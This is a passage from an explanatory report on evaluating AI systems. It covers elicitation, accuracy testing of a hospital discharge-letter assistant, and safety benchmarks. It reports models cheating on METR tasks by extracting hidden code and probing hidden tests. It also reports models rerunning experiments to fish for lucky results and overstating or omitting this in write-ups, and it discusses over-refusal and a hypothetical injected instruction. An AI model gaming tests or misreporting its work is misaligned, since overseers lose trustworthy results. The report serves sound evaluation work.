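Splitting the data leaves fewer records for the final test, which makes its result less precise. If the supplier of the hospital assistant had 100 difficult records, it might explore with 4, tune on 75 and keep 21 for the final test. If the model succeeded on about half of those 21, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 21 percentage points either way. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share. METR does the opposite, choosing a harness and fixing spurious failures on a small development set, then running the agent on a separate, larger test set.

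Overfitting matters less when the claim is only that the model can do one particular task. If a prompt gets the model to produce a correct medication list for a patient without giving away the answer, the model can produce that list, even if the patient's record came from the tuning set. Overfitting becomes a problem when someone expects the success rate on the tuning set to hold for other records.

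The network tells evaluators to check failed runs for misread instructions and subtle refusals as well as bugs. The company hosting the model can also cause failures, since hosts may run the same model with different memory limits or numerical precision. As a quick check, evaluators can compare their results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap.

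Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to report the exact model version they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, the tools and the limit on computation. Without these details, readers can't know the conditions under which a model failed.

### What success and failure prove

Evaluators can prove that a model has an ability by finding one procedure that works and that others can reproduce. If a procedure fails, the model may still have the ability, and evaluators would have to rule out every other possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, to show that it doesn't.

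A success must be genuine to show that a model has a capability. If the model succeeds repeatedly, luck is an unlikely explanation, but it could be cheating or recalling a memorised answer each time. Evaluators therefore have to check how it succeeded, and sometimes they still can't tell what the results mean.

METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. The 50% time horizon, METR's usual measure, is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

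| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the work without the shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The two higher estimates are also well past 16 hours, above which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

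METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, so the test provides no usable upper limit. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends mostly on the benchmark scores, because a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

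METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer rules might therefore reduce cheating and improve the estimate, and so might tasks without exploitable bugs.

### Can a model invent a training method?

Failure is especially hard to interpret on open-ended work, where nobody can list all the approaches a model might have taken. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training other models. The goal was to beat a strong existing method by as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) had. SDPO is a recent method, developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

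On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. The remaining improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups made their results look better than they were, so an evaluator who relied on the write-ups would have recorded two successes. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look good. In its working notes, Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models also overstated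 the novelty of their methods.

Newer models came out before Epoch finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Its score is some evidence that it can implement a known idea, but almost none that it can invent one. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several discouraging experiments.

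Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Neither Fable 5 with the paper nor the models that had memorised the method matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them, which seems right for these agents under these conditions. But if a model fails even when given the method, its failure without the method is weaker evidence about its ability to have the idea, because it might have had a good idea and been unable to make it work.

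A separate experiment shows that a failure can depend on the procedure even when the budget is generous. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to work on the research questions of unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. Each agent had stopped with more than half of its model-use budget unspent and hours left before the deadline, although its instructions encouraged it to use the money. The agents might have produced better papers if the harness had made them continue. But the researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and found that the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and answered criticism by adding caveats, which more time alone probably wouldn't have fixed.

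### Making a failure more informative

Laboratories often run a positive control, which means testing a sample known to contain the substance they are looking for. If the test doesn't detect the substance there, a negative result elsewhere means little. Evaluators can likewise run their procedure on a model known to have the ability in question. This could be an older model with well-documented results, or a model trained to show the ability only when the prompt contains a password. With the second kind, evaluators check whether their procedure brings out the ability without the password. The more often the procedure finds the ability in models that have it, the stronger the evidence from a later negative result.

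A procedure that passes a positive control may still fail on a different model. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, apparently with the official harness, so someone using Opus 5 as a positive control would have concluded that the harness could bring out skill at the benchmark's games. But the same harness hid most of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. A control is more convincing if the model used for it resembles the new model in its training and in how it handles long tasks.

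Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. The network says that elicitation should bring out ability at the level relevant to the purpose, which is not always the maximum. A hospital that wants to know what its staff could get from an assistant can test it with only the prompts and tools the staff would have. For misuse, the appropriate standard is what a determined attacker could do with a realistic amount of money, skill and time. If anyone can download the model, that attacker can also train it further, so the evaluators should try that too.

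This standard is hard to meet. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, whereas attackers may have months, and only one of them has to find a method that works. Attackers also bring their own knowledge, and measuring what a person and a model can do together requires a trial with human participants. If the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it, its failure is inconclusive however much effort the evaluators put in.

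A safety margin allows for some of the ability that evaluators missed. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 30% of a set of tasks, and adds safeguards at 20%, leaving a margin of 10 points. If elicitation went as badly as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, the developer would measure 13.3% and add no safeguards, although the model could reach 38.3%. The developer would have needed a margin of at least 17 points, and could not have known that from the 13.3% alone. Past gains from elicitation are probably the best guide to the size of a margin, but they vary widely between models and tasks. With a very wide margin, the developer will restrict many harmless models.

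Retesting can reveal abilities that evaluators had no way to find in the original test. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games tripled without any change to the model, so evaluators should record when a model failed a test and which tools it had. Developers should repeat important tests when better harnesses or new tools appear, and when falling prices let users make many more attempts. If a retest reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can add safeguards to a model it hosts or withdraw it. The developer can also warn people who have already downloaded the model, but can't take back their copies.

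## Functional accuracy testing: checking that a system does its job

Functional accuracy testing measures how often a system does its job correctly. A model that can produce a correct medication list in one of ten attempts may still fail a ward doctor who asks for a single draft. Evaluators run the finished product on the work the buyer wants it for and compare the results with a standard they wrote down beforehand.

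The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is one of the more detailed guides to this kind of test. Version 1.0 of these voluntary guidelines came out in January 2026. The kit covers products built on language models and includes risks such as data leakage, but its chapter on inaccuracy is largely a manual for functional accuracy testing.

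### Writing down the job

The specification states what the product should do and what counts as correct. For the discharge assistant, a correct letter might give the main diagnosis, list every medicine the patient goes home with and the correct dose, explain any changes and state the follow-up. The hospital also has to settle borderline cases, such as whether it is an error to leave out an allergy that the family doctor already knows about. Otherwise, two doctors may judge these cases differently and give the same assistant different scores.

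A specification should also define when the product ought to decline. IMDA recommends asking a product questions outside its job, such as a question about criminal law for a shop's chatbot, and counting a refusal as correct. If a patient's medication chart is missing, the assistant should leave a gap in the letter and flag it. The hospital should count a guess as an error even if it turns out to be right.

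Test conditions should match those on the wards. Singapore AISI tells evaluators to access the product the way users do and to reproduce its connections to other software and any memory of earlier sessions. If the assistant remembers a patient's previous letters, a test that starts every case with an empty memory doesn't test the assistant as it is used on the wards.

Test cases should come from the system's expected use. In the hospital's first test, the assistant wrote 460 of 500 letters without an error. Suppose the supplier then studied the 40 faulty letters and fixed what it could. The hospital now needs fresh cases, so it draws 400 other discharges at random.

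A random sample includes each kind of patient in roughly the usual proportion, so it contains few rare cases. If 2% of patients have a blood thinner changed on their last day, 400 discharges will include about eight of them. The hospital can test the system on 100 more such patients, but it should report those results separately. Otherwise, the overall score will no longer estimate accuracy on the wards.

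### Choosing metrics by the cost of each error

A letter can state something false or leave out something true. To measure both, evaluators can break the output and the expected answer into separate claims and calculate

precision = accurate claims in the output / all claims in the output

recall = accurate claims in the output / all claims in the expected answer

IMDA suggests that the developer of a question-answering product may care more about precision than recall, since users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. Someone who asks for every contract clause that bears on a dispute needs recall as well as precision. A family doctor also needs both, because they have no reason to ask about a medicine that the letter doesn't mention.

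Developers can also game these measures unintentionally. A summary that copies its source word for word contains nothing unsupported and leaves nothing out, so IMDA advises also measuring length. A discharge letter that reproduced the whole record would be accurate but too long to be useful to a family doctor.

Neither measure reflects how much harm an error does, so the hospital asks its two reviewing doctors to classify every error as minor or dangerous. An error is dangerous if it could seriously harm the patient if nobody noticed it.

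### Setting the pass mark

IMDA tells organisations to set a threshold before the test, so that nobody can change it to fit the result. It gives no universal figure, because a mistake in a diagnosis matters more than one in a poem. An organisation can instead compare the product with an earlier version, a competing product or the people who do the work now. If the hospital's doctors make an error in 5% of letters, a 3% error rate for the assistant looks good, provided its errors aren't more serious than theirs.

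For some failures, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", a condition that the product must meet whatever its overall score. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines this approach with a minimum overall score. By default, 95% of responses must be safe, but even one response that could seriously mislead citizens calls for investigation and a fix.

IMDA allows organisations to revise a threshold after the test, in either direction, if they document the evidence. Tightening it is fairly harmless, and loosening it is reasonable if something outside the test has changed, such as the hospital adding a pharmacist's check. But an organisation whose product has just failed is badly placed to judge whether the threshold was too strict, so someone without a stake in the launch should probably decide.

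### Twelve errors in 400 letters

Suppose the hospital requires that at least 95% of the letters be free of errors and that none contain a dangerous error. The assistant gets 388 letters right and 12 wrong. Nine of the errors are minor, such as a vitamin tablet that the patient had stopped taking. The other three are dangerous: an old dose of a blood thinner, a heart drug that the ward had withdrawn, and a missing scan for a suspected tumour.

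| | Letters | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 12 of 400 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Dangerous error | 3 of 400 | 0.75% | 0.15% to 2.2% |

These are exact binomial intervals, because the standard-error formula works poorly when errors are rare. For the dangerous errors, the formula gives a range from −0.1% to 1.6%. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low. The exact method excludes true rates at which the observed count would be surprising. If 2.2% of letters had dangerous errors, a sample of 400 would contain three or fewer such letters only about 2.5% of the time.

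The hospital now knows the overall error rate to within a factor of about three, but the rate of dangerous errors only to within a factor of 14. If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, the assistant could produce between about 30 and 440 dangerous drafts a year, before any doctor checks them.

An accuracy of 97% shows none of this. A rival product with 16 minor errors and no dangerous ones would score 96%, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose the product with the dangerous errors. But three dangerous errors are only weak evidence that the rival is safer. If the two products were equally dangerous and three dangerous errors turned up between them, all three would fall on the same product a quarter of the time.

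Averages on other scales have the same weakness. AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that develops AI testing tools, describes a safety test of a chatbot that answers health questions for the public. The testers scored responses from 1 (fully complies with an inappropriate request) to 5 (refuses and redirects the user) and warned that an overall score of 4.9 could hide critical risks. A simple average of 4.9 over 500 responses can include a dozen responses with the worst possible score.

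The assistant fails the hospital's second condition, so the supplier has to fix the dangerous errors and have the assistant tested again. Whether it meets the first condition depends on the wording. The observed accuracy of 97% is above 95%, but the lower end of the confidence interval is 94.8%. If the hospital had required the whole interval to lie above 95%, the assistant could have made at most 11 errors. This stricter rule gives better protection against a lucky sample, but the hospital has to choose a rule before it sees the number of errors.

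### Testing the components

The hospital can test whole letters to learn whether they are good enough, and evaluators can test the system's parts to find out why some aren't. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which one component searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a request and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer. A wrong answer may mean that the search found the wrong documents, or that it found the right ones but the model misinterpreted or didn't use them.

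IMDA recommends testing components even when the outputs look satisfactory, because a product can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents. Suppose the hospital checks which medication chart the assistant used for each of the 400 letters and finds that it retrieved an outdated one 30 times. In 21 of those cases the letter was still right, because the patient's medicines hadn't changed since the older chart, and in the other nine it was wrong. The retrieval step therefore fails in 7.5% of cases, although only 3% of the letters contain an error of any kind. If the wards start changing medicines more often just before discharge, the assistant's accuracy will fall even if the assistant hasn't changed.

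Evaluators can test a component in isolation, or run the whole product with and without it. To test retrieval, they compare the documents the search returned with those it should have returned, again using precision and recall. IMDA suggests starting with recall, since language models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant material but can't use a document they never received. If recall is high and the answers are still poor, the search may be returning too much. To test the writing step, evaluators measure grounding (also called faithfulness), the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved documents support. The nine letters based on an outdated chart could have perfect grounding, because the model accurately repeated what it received.

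Evaluators may also check an agent's intermediate actions. Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact sequence only if the product has to follow a fixed workflow. An agent that is free to choose its own steps may do the job properly in an unexpected order, so it is better to check, for example, whether it updated the right file.

### The Singapore Airlines search assistant

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how the testing company worked with IMDA and Singapore Airlines to evaluate an assistant that answers travel questions on the airline's public website. The assistant searches the airline's own databases by keyword and by meaning, then passes what it finds to a language model. The testers considered five kinds of risk and, after allowing for the safeguards already in place, concentrated on wrong or incomplete answers. A traveller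 who gets the wrong entry requirements, for example, may lose the money spent on a trip.

The test had 2,800 questions. The airline supplied questions from its internal tests, with the correct answers and the documents that contained them. Resaro made versions of these questions with misspellings and synonyms like those in real queries. These versions made up about a third of the final set, and a language model generated the rest, along with their answers.

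Resaro used a language model to split each response and each correct answer into claims. A second model, acting as judge, checked whether the correct answer supported each claim in the response, which gave precision, and whether the response contained each claim in the correct answer, which gave recall. Resaro combined them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer to a question about entry requirements has four claims, and a response gives three of them and adds nothing false. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is 0.86. The score is the same whether the missing claim is that the traveller needs a visa or that the visa office closes at five. Resaro lists the weighting of claims by importance as future work.

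In the second stage, Resaro measured retrieval precision, retrieval recall and faithfulness to find the source of any errors. It ran both stages on the original and the altered questions. If misspellings lower retrieval recall, for example, the developers should work on the search before they rewrite the model's instructions.

Resaro left the pass mark to the airline, which knows how much error it can tolerate. Resaro published the method but not the scores, so the case is a useful template but doesn't show how accurate the assistant is. The test ran each question only once, and Resaro names repeated runs as another improvement, partly because they would reveal which questions the assistant gets wrong every time.

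Resaro chose a narrower metric for another product, FinMate, which summarises money-laundering alerts for investigators at financial institutions. IMDA reports that Resaro scored the summaries on precision, using 400 samples in English and Mandarin, some with deliberate faults such as missing values. Precision is a sensible way to catch invented facts, but a summary could leave out the most suspicious transfer and still score 100%, so an institution worried about missing crimes would want to measure recall too.

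### Repeated runs and long tasks

An agent may have to get many steps right in a row. If it has a 97% chance of success at each of ten steps, the failures are independent and any failure spoils the result, its chance of completing the task is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

To complete 97% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

Real agents can do better or worse than 74%. An agent completes 97% of tasks if the same 3% cause all the failures, but only 70% if no two failures fall on the same task. An agent that notices and repairs half its mistakes would complete about 86%, again assuming independent failures. Evaluators should therefore measure success on whole tasks. The multiplication is mainly useful for explaining why a product can disappoint even though every component did well in its own test.

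Where repeating a whole test costs too much, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating a smaller part, such as the cases with borderline results. But if the hospital reran only the 12 faulty letters and eight came out right, it could not claim that the assistant was 99% accurate, because some of the 388 good letters might have come out wrong on a second attempt.

The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft guide have since published the final version of their study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked each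 agent how confident it was in its work.

They score outcome consistency for a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over the tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, explains that an earlier formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so consistency figures from the preprint are out of date. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. With only five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would still average 0.2. The least accurate agent, which completes only 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. A consistency score therefore means little without the accuracy beside it.

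Reliability still lagged behind accuracy when newer models were included. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks but hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton University researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Part of the lag may arise because Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Most agents already coped well with failing tools and changed formats, so their robustness scores had little room to rise. But the individual measures also show weaknesses. Many agents that could handle a broken tool did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

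Recent agents are better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at identifying which tasks they got wrong. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those reports which fifth of the work to check. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The discharge assistant is being used in the safer of these two ways only as long as the doctors who sign its letters read them properly.

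### Exam scores and accepted work

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answered 74.2% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made from real freelance projects. Epoch AI's overview of the benchmark, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, gives the total as 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).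 A score of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects.

The 33-point difference has no meaning as a quantity because the two tests' percentages aren't on the same scale. It matters more to a buyer that the exam score doesn't predict the automation rate. In late 2025, when leading models scored between 25% and 41% on the exam, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. The best exam score has since less than doubled, while the automation rate has risen more than sixteenfold. Better software around the models may account for some of that rise, since the Center for AI Safety had already paired newer models with stronger scaffolding when it updated its results. A freelance project requires many details to be right rather than a single answer, so an architect's client may reject a whole set of drawings because a staircase doesn't reach the next floor.

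The index is much closer to a functional accuracy test than the exam is, but it covers a mixture of jobs that no single employer has. A firm that needs only architectural drawings can't tell from a score of 41.3% how many of its own projects the model would complete. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index and similar tests to correlate with real usefulness. They add that even a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. For these tasks, someone has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files.

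An employer can get a more direct answer by testing models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that published the report. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An employer with simpler tasks might well have accepted the same models' work.

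### What a pass covers

If the supplier repairs the retrieval step and the assistant then meets both conditions on 400 new discharges, the hospital has good evidence that this version is fit to draft letters for patients like those in the sample, using records kept as its wards keep them now. That evidence weakens if the assistant, the patients or the record-keeping changes. IMDA advises repeating the tests at regular intervals and after any significant change to the product, such as a new underlying model or new instructions.

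The test didn't cover misuse. All 400 requests were for a discharge letter, so the test didn't show whether a curious employee could get the assistant to reveal a neighbour's records. The sample may also have left out unusual users. If the hospital opens a children's ward next year, the assistant will have to handle doses based on body weight, which it may never have done in the test.

The reviewing doctors also did not look for side effects outside the letters. The assistant might slow down the records system for everyone else, or junior doctors who no longer write letters might stop reading the charts closely. An accurate letter can also do harm. If it reports a teenager's pregnancy and the family doctor's office posts a copy to her parents, the letter would still count as a success in the hospital's test.

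## Risk testing: from possible harms to tests

To catch harms like the disclosure of a teenager's pregnancy, someone has to think of them before designing the test. Risk testers therefore start with a harm, work back through the events that would cause it, and look for one they can test, whereas people who use a benchmark start with a set of questions and work out what the scores mean.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its capabilities. The user may intend the harm, as when someone asks how to injure themselves, or it may be accidental, as when someone asks for a drug dose and gets the wrong one. NIST (2025) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, so a test that measures only how often something goes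 wrong is not enough to estimate risk.

### From a harm to a test

The hospital's safety officer can work through five steps:

1. List the possible harms, using past incidents and the knowledge of ward doctors, pharmacists and the privacy officer.
2. Write a threat model for each harm, listing the steps that lead to it.
3. Find a step that a test can observe. This is usually an early one, since nobody can let a patient bleed to complete a test.
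4. Choose a method that suits the step, such as fixed test cases, a search for failures or a study with people.
5. Record which steps remain untested.

The table applies the procedure to three harms.

| | Outdated dose | Disclosed pregnancy | Curious employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the harm | A ward changes a patient's blood thinner, the draft repeats the old dose, the doctor signs it, and the patient takes the wrong dose and bleeds | A 16-year-old asks the ward not to tell her parents she is pregnant, the letter mentions it without a warning, and the family doctor's office posts a copy home | An employee asks for a letter about a neighbour, the assistant reads the neighbour's record, and the employee spreads what it says |
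| Step the test observes | Whether the signing doctor notices the old dose | Whether the draft marks the pregnancy as confidential | Whether the assistant reveals anything from the record |
| Method | A simulation in which doctors sign drafts with planted errors | Pairs of artificial records that differ only in the patient's request | Red teaming with staff accounts and an invented neighbour |
| What remains untested | How many patients would take the wrong dose, and how many would bleed | What the family doctor's office does with a confidential letter | Employees who may open the record for their work and misuse it |

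The hospital already knows that the assistant repeated the old dose in 9 of 300 letters based on difficult artificial records. It now asks 20 doctors to sign 30 drafts each, two of which contain an old dose, and they miss 10 of the 40 errors. If 400 of its 20,000 discharges a year involve a late change to a blood thinner, a rough estimate is

wrong letters sent per year = 400 × 0.03 × 0.25 = 3

The 3% may be an overestimate, because the artificial records were harder than most real ones, and the 25% may be an underestimate, because doctors in a study probably read more carefully than doctors at the end of a shift. The estimate is still useful for deciding what to fix. Halving the doctors' rate of missed errors would help as much as halving the assistant's error rate, and highlighting every changed dose in the draft might be an easier first step.

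In the pregnancy test, a good draft tells the family doctor about the pregnancy, because the doctor needs to know before prescribing anything, and marks the information as confidential. The testers therefore count a draft as a failure if it leaves the pregnancy out or discloses it without a confidentiality warning. If they counted only disclosures, an assistant that never mentioned a pregnancy would get a perfect score.

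Writing the third threat model may be more useful than running the test, because it shows that the harm depends on the assistant being able to read records that the employee can't. The hospital can restrict the assistant to records that the employee using it may open, then check that restriction with ordinary software tests.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety evaluation as scientists read a paper, by asking what it measured and what claims that supports. The fifth step makes those questions much easier to answer. Without it, someone who reads that the hospital "tested for disclosure of pregnancies" might assume that the test tracked the letter all the way to the family's home.

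### Why no test set covers all risks

No set of tests can certify that a supplier has tested for "all risks", even if a buyer asks for this. IMDA's *Starter Kit* divides possible failures into known failures, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The outdated dose is a known failure because testers have seen it and can count how often it occurs. A known unknown would arise if the safety officer realised that patient records include scanned letters from outside the hospital, and that one of them could contain text addressed to the assistant, such as an instruction to add a sedative. Nobody would yet know whether the assistant would obey, but testers could find out. An unknown unknown is a failure that nobody has thought of, so nobody has written a test for it, and passing every existing test does not show that no such failures remain.

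Testers can't try every situation even for the harms they have listed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* makes this point about the company's own models and calls its tests proxies for behaviour in the situations a model might encounter. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators can, with enough effort, assess certain risks of misuse but can't robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems.

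A mandatory list at least prevents developers from skipping the obvious harms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers who follow the EU's code of practice identify risks from their model's capabilities and likely uses. Whatever they find, they must also assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

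Developers can also argue openly that their list is good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a threat model for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, with specific pathways to harm, and defends a series of claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient. Critics can dispute that claim by naming a pathway that Anthropic missed, but they would find it much harder to dispute a bare statement that a model passed its safety tests.

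### Safety benchmarks and the trouble with refusal rates

The cheapest method is a safety benchmark, a set of risky requests. The simplest way to score it is to count refusals, but this can reward bad behaviour. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well without supporting a person in crisis or directing them to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would enable harm.

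Suppose two models get 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One refuses 98 of the harmful requests and 40 of the harmless ones, and the other refuses 95 and 3. A test with only harmful requests ranks the first model higher, although it would often refuse to answer a nurse's ordinary question about overdoses. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* therefore counts both harm and excessive refusal as failures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that gives a high score only to models that turn down harmful requests without also turning down harmless ones. The score draws on four existing public tests and a new one, which checks whether models still refuse when requests use common tricks. It is still useful to look at the two rates separately, because in a combined score, answering more harmless questions can offset helping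 with more attacks.

Tests with one message per case miss harms that develop over a conversation. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's recommendations in which a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. The tested model fails if any of its responses in the conversation is inappropriate. If a model has a 2% chance of such a response at each of ten turns, and the turns are independent, it will fail about 18% of conversations (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 2% in a test of opening messages alone.

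In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a test for a single kind of harm. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 model variants, and looked for 14 behaviours. It made the simulated users more realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for support. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but sometimes still struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A benchmark of direct requests would have shown the improvement but not this remaining weakness.

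Anthropic also recommends that measurement specialists work with experts on the harm. For the discharge assistant, a statistician could choose the sample and a pharmacist could identify the dangerous dosing errors. Testers need to protect the outside world from the test, particularly when they have switched off a model's safeguards. Ryan reports that after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and began real-time monitoring of the web-search tests that still needed that access.

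### What popular benchmarks leave out

Developers who rely on well-known benchmarks may not be testing for the most serious harms. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked the questions in six benchmarks against 22 categories from the EU's code of practice. Thirteen categories are capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine are propensities, or tendencies, such as inventing facts. The benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, too many to classify by hand, so experts labelled a sample of 597. The language model that agreed best with the experts then classified the full set. Its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

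More than half of the questions tested for invented facts. Five categories had no questions:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automated AI research
- collusion with other AI systems
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems

Cyberattack capabilities had 31 questions and CBRN capabilities had 17.

Even the larger totals can be misleading. Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions to loss of control, but 813 of them were in the category for misalignment with human values and were mostly philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still resist being shut down. Similarly, many of the questions they linked to invented facts were ordinary exam questions, which they counted because a wrong answer is a false statement.

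The smallest counts are imprecise. If a category has 31 questions among 194,955, a random sample of 597 will probably contain none of them, so the experts' labels provide almost no evidence of how well the language model recognises such questions. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Prandi and colleagues left SecureBio, a specialised biology test, out of the six benchmarks they studied, though they noted that OpenAI and Anthropic also used it. Their study is strong evidence that these popular benchmarks neglect serious risks, but other tests may cover those risks.

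A later project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), assembled tests for all four of the code's specified risks. The researchers selected 1,188 test cases from 19 public benchmarks and ran them on 18 models. They reworded each case in four ways and placed it in a simulated work setting, with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to get the job done. A person compared a sample of the altered cases with the originals and judged that 83% of them still tested the same harm.

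Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues scored each model on its worst response to a case instead of its average response. Some of that drop would occur even if the wording made no difference. A model with an independent 90% chance of responding safely to each of five wordings of a case would average 90% but respond safely to all five only 59% of the time. The worst-case score is still relevant to misuse, since an attacker can rephrase a request until one version works.

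Emmerson and colleagues warn that coverage remains uneven and some harms may be missing. Readers of the results may overlook these gaps. In a small survey of people who had tried the project's website, 20 of 21 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### Different hazards, different rankings

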